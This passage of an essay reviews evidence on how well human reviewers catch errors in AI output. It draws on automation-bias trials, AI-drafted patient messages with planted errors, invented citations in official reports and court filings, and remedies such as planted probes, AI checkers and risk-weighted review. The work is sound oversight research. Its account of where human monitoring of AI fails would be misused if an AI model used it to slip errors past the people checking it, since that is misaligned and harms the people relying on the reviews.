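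The formula treats all errors alike and assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. In the benefits agency example, model A made 10 serious errors and 30 minor ones, and model B made 2 and 58. If caseworkers catch no minor errors, and a serious error costs 100 times as much as a minor one, A is the better choice only when

8 × 100 × (1 − *d*) < 28,

where *d* is now the share of serious errors that caseworkers catch. The 8 is the number of extra serious errors A makes, and the 28 is the number of minor errors it avoids. Caseworkers would therefore have to catch more than 96.5% of serious errors.

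### Rare errors and plausible ones

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six, so those seven were visible.

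The effect can be much larger. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. But the readers in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* missed rare targets no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was easy.

Making errors rarer is still worthwhile if miss rates rise as they did in the mammography study. Cancers were about 50 times rarer in the clinic than in the experiment, but the miss rate was only two and a half times as high, so reviewers missed about 3 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in the clinic, compared with 60 in the experiment. A better model would leave more errors after review only if the detection rate fell much more steeply than this.

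It might do so if the errors that remain are also harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six Python programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code had a fault that the supplied checks did not detect, and in two, it had a fault that made the checks fail. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

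Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a result. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the fault and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it. Experienced programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the pattern is real, people reviewing a model that is usually right will rarely see the failures that remind them to look closely.

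### Four bad drafts among eighteen

The best-known test of reviewers' ability to catch a language model's errors concerns messages to patients. In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 invented patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

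- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors could edit or replace AI-generated drafts before sending them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and on average the doctors missed two thirds of them. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged, while others edited it but left the error in. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

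The rarity of errors is unlikely to explain much of this, since more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. The experiment had no group of doctors answering without drafts, so it doesn't show how many would have missed the child's emergency anyway. It was also a simulation, and a doctor might read a real parent's message more carefully. Still, the results don't support a hospital relying on its doctors to catch two thirds of errors or more.

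### Trials with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Researchers first described it in aviation. One of the clearest estimates comes from an experiment by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

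| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Trials with language models have generally found smaller effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

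Doctors offered only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some with errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the harm was confined to the three faulty cases, the drop in those would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

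Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases with either system, so they rejected biased advice no more often than fair advice. Changing the system helped more than relying on reviewers to disagree with it. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias, though it did not eliminate it. Reviewers can miss false statements in the same way, although a biased recommendation is not quite a false statement.

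### When reviewers help

Reviewers often do better after seeing an AI's answer than they would alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw an answer with linked sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

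By the reported counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so it was more accurate alone than with the physicians reviewing its answers. They corrected 31 of its 92 errors but gave wrong answers in 67 cases where it was right, mostly by keeping their own first answer. This does not mean that CORA should treat patients by itself, because the questions came from published tests that the underlying model may have seen in training, and it did much worse on open-ended questions from newer case reports.

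Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Results were also better for creating content than for making decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, likewise found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well alone.

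Some evidence therefore supports *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* and other defences of the process-level view, but mostly for tasks where the reviewer is better than the model. There will be fewer such tasks as models overtake their reviewers. A reviewer who is less accurate overall can still help by checking information the model lacks, such as how a patient looks, but that is different from reviewing the model's answer.

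A randomised trial in cardiology was more encouraging about hallucinations. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the AI system's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the system usually identified the hallucinations, and their assessments had fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it probably leaves out any hallucination that none of them noticed.

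Records from real messaging systems also suggest that doctors don't accept whatever they see. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used the AI drafts 19.4% of the time. The logs covered more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in other pilots also used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent.

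A clinician may discard a draft because it is long or sounds wrong, without noticing a false statement in it. Clinicians keep the drafts that look good, and the doctors in Biro's study liked the drafts they saw. Neither the logs nor the pilots show how many errors got through.

### Invented references in official reports

Some errors survive every stage of review and appear in published documents. The Australian welfare report for which Deloitte refunded part of its fee also contained an invented quotation from the court ruling in Deanna Amato's case, the test case against Robodebt. Deloitte and the government department both had the chance to check it before publication. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problems afterwards.

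In a similar case in May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that at least seven sources cited in a White House report on children's health did not exist. In September, CBC News reported at least 15 apparently invented citations in a plan for schools in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. The number has grown each year even though courts penalise lawyers for them.

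These cases show that reviewers miss errors, but not how often. A thousand bad filings would be 0.1% of the total if lawyers had used AI in a million filings, but 5% if they had used it in 20,000. Nobody records the fake references that a careful colleague deleted before publication. Invented references are also unusually easy for outsiders to find, since anyone can search for a title. A false summary of a real source takes longer to expose. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes legal research tools that cite real cases for principles the cases do not contain. Official reports probably contain more errors of this kind than anyone has noticed.

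### Whether serious errors stand out

Biro's experiment gives little reason to think that reviewers catch serious errors more often than minor ones. Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the child's diabetic emergency, so they missed it at least as often as the average error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people reviewing an AI agent's work missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

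How easily someone notices an error seems to depend more on what it looks like than on how much harm it does. A caseworker can see a misspelt street name on the page, but can find an omitted disability only by going back to the file. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check independently. This is a problem for a benefits agency, since its most harmful errors may be the hardest to check.

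People try harder when more is at stake. Some of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work more closely. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but a target's frequency affected their search more than its reward did. Reviewers also have to recognise that the stakes are high. For example, a doctor who accepts that a child has a stomach bug has no reason to treat the message as urgent.

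A proper test of whether reviewers catch the errors that matter would plant errors that are equally easy to see but differ in how much harm they would do. Nobody appears to have run one. The existing evidence comes from a handful of errors, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. Still, the catch rates found so far are far below the 96.5% that would make model A the better choice. If caseworkers caught 20% of serious errors and 60% of minor ones, model A's remaining errors would cost 812 and model B's about 183, so review would slightly increase B's relative advantage.

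### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Airports project images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags to train screeners and monitor their performance. An agency could similarly plant errors in its summaries and remove them before anyone decides a claim.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting targets helps people find rare ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added trials with a planted T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no increase in false alarms. Later experiments suggest that this worked by making targets seem more common, and that the planted targets have to resemble the real ones. Planting misspelt street names would therefore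 probably do little to help caseworkers find omitted disabilities.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested planted targets against having two people read every image, at the same total workload. In the more realistic experiment, people found more of the simulated tumours with planted targets but also raised more false alarms. They were about equally good at telling tumours from harmless spots under both methods, and Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial. An agency that considers a missed disability much worse than an unnecessary check might still want planted targets.

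Planted errors also let an agency measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which it needs to know to tell whether its process meets any standard. The test has to be fairly large. If caseworkers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. To show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 96.5% of serious errors, they would have to catch about 85 planted ones without missing one.

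### Marking doubtful passages and linking sources

Another remedy is to tell reviewers where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 doctors who had AI training and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a traffic-light colour. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case ratings.

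Clearer presentation does not always help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and became more confident, but were no more accurate. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which step-by-step reasoning improved diagnosis most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

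According to research cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), systems that force people to think before they accept an answer also reduce over-reliance, but people like them less. Busy caseworkers may look for ways around them.

Links to sources can help or mislead. When CORA was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so CORA's errors in the second group may simply have been more convincing. Even so, a link seems to protect readers only if they can tell that the source does not support the claim. Links also cannot reveal an omission, because a missing claim has no link to check.

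### Second readers and AI checkers

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. In practice they often miss the same ones. According to Becker and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether a second reader reduces misses of rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that adding reviewers may help less than expected because rarity pushes them all towards answering "no", and combining their answers does not cancel this shared bias.

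Fatigue does not affect AI checkers, and several recent tests have measured how many known errors they catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker on published AI papers, measuring how many of 90 planted errors it caught and how many of its 316 flags on real papers were false alarms.

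| Test | Known errors caught | False alarms among flags |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak, best single system | 71% | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 | 84% | About 59% |
| *To Err Is Human* | 60% | 17% |

(Liu and colleagues give a combined score for GPT-5, from which the false alarm figure follows.)

These rates compare well with those of Biro's doctors, though the tasks were very different. Litvak's systems combined caught 93 of the 100 errors, because they often missed different ones. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions. Litvak had deleted information from the papers, and the checkers had nothing to compare them with. A benefits agency is in a better position because its checker can read the claimant's file. Subtle errors are a problem for machines as well as people. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most systems caught fewer subtle errors than blatant ones.

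### Spending review time where errors cost most

Any remedy uses up reviewers' time, so an agency has to decide how to divide it among outputs. The best evidence for dividing it unequally comes from breast screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, an AI system sent most mammograms to one radiologist and only those it rated riskiest to two. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. The radiologists using the AI system also saw its marks on suspicious areas, so the two groups differed in more than how radiologists' time was divided.

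Reviewing only the cases an AI system flags is riskier than also reviewing some unflagged ones, because nobody looks for the errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for SNAP, the American food benefit. When the AI caught fewer errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by also reviewing some unflagged ones. When the AI caught every error it was assumed able to find, these numbers rose only to 21 and 27. The results depend on assumed rates, including that 80% of flags are real errors.

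Both systems direct attention to cases that are likely to contain something, but an agency can also consider how much harm an error would do. Suppose it has 100 hours to review 1,000 summaries, 100 of which point towards refusing a claim. Those 100 contain 5 errors, each doing 100 units of harm, and the other 900 contain 45 errors, each doing 10 units. If caseworkers spend 6 minutes on every summary and catch 40% of the errors in each group, 30 errors remain, doing 570 units of harm. If they instead spend 30 minutes on each likely refusal and catch 80% of the errors there, they have just over 3 minutes for each of the other summaries. If they catch 20% of the errors in those, 37 errors remain, but the harm falls to 460 units.

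The second policy leaves more errors but does less harm, so it is worse by a uniform standard and better by a decision-relative one. These catch rates are invented, and the agency would have to measure its own. The policy suits omitted disabilities, because leaving one out makes a refusal more likely, which sends the summary for a longer check. Summaries with errors in the claimant's favour would mostly get the short check, so the agency would need to compare a random sample of approved claims with the full files to estimate how many of these errors it was missing.
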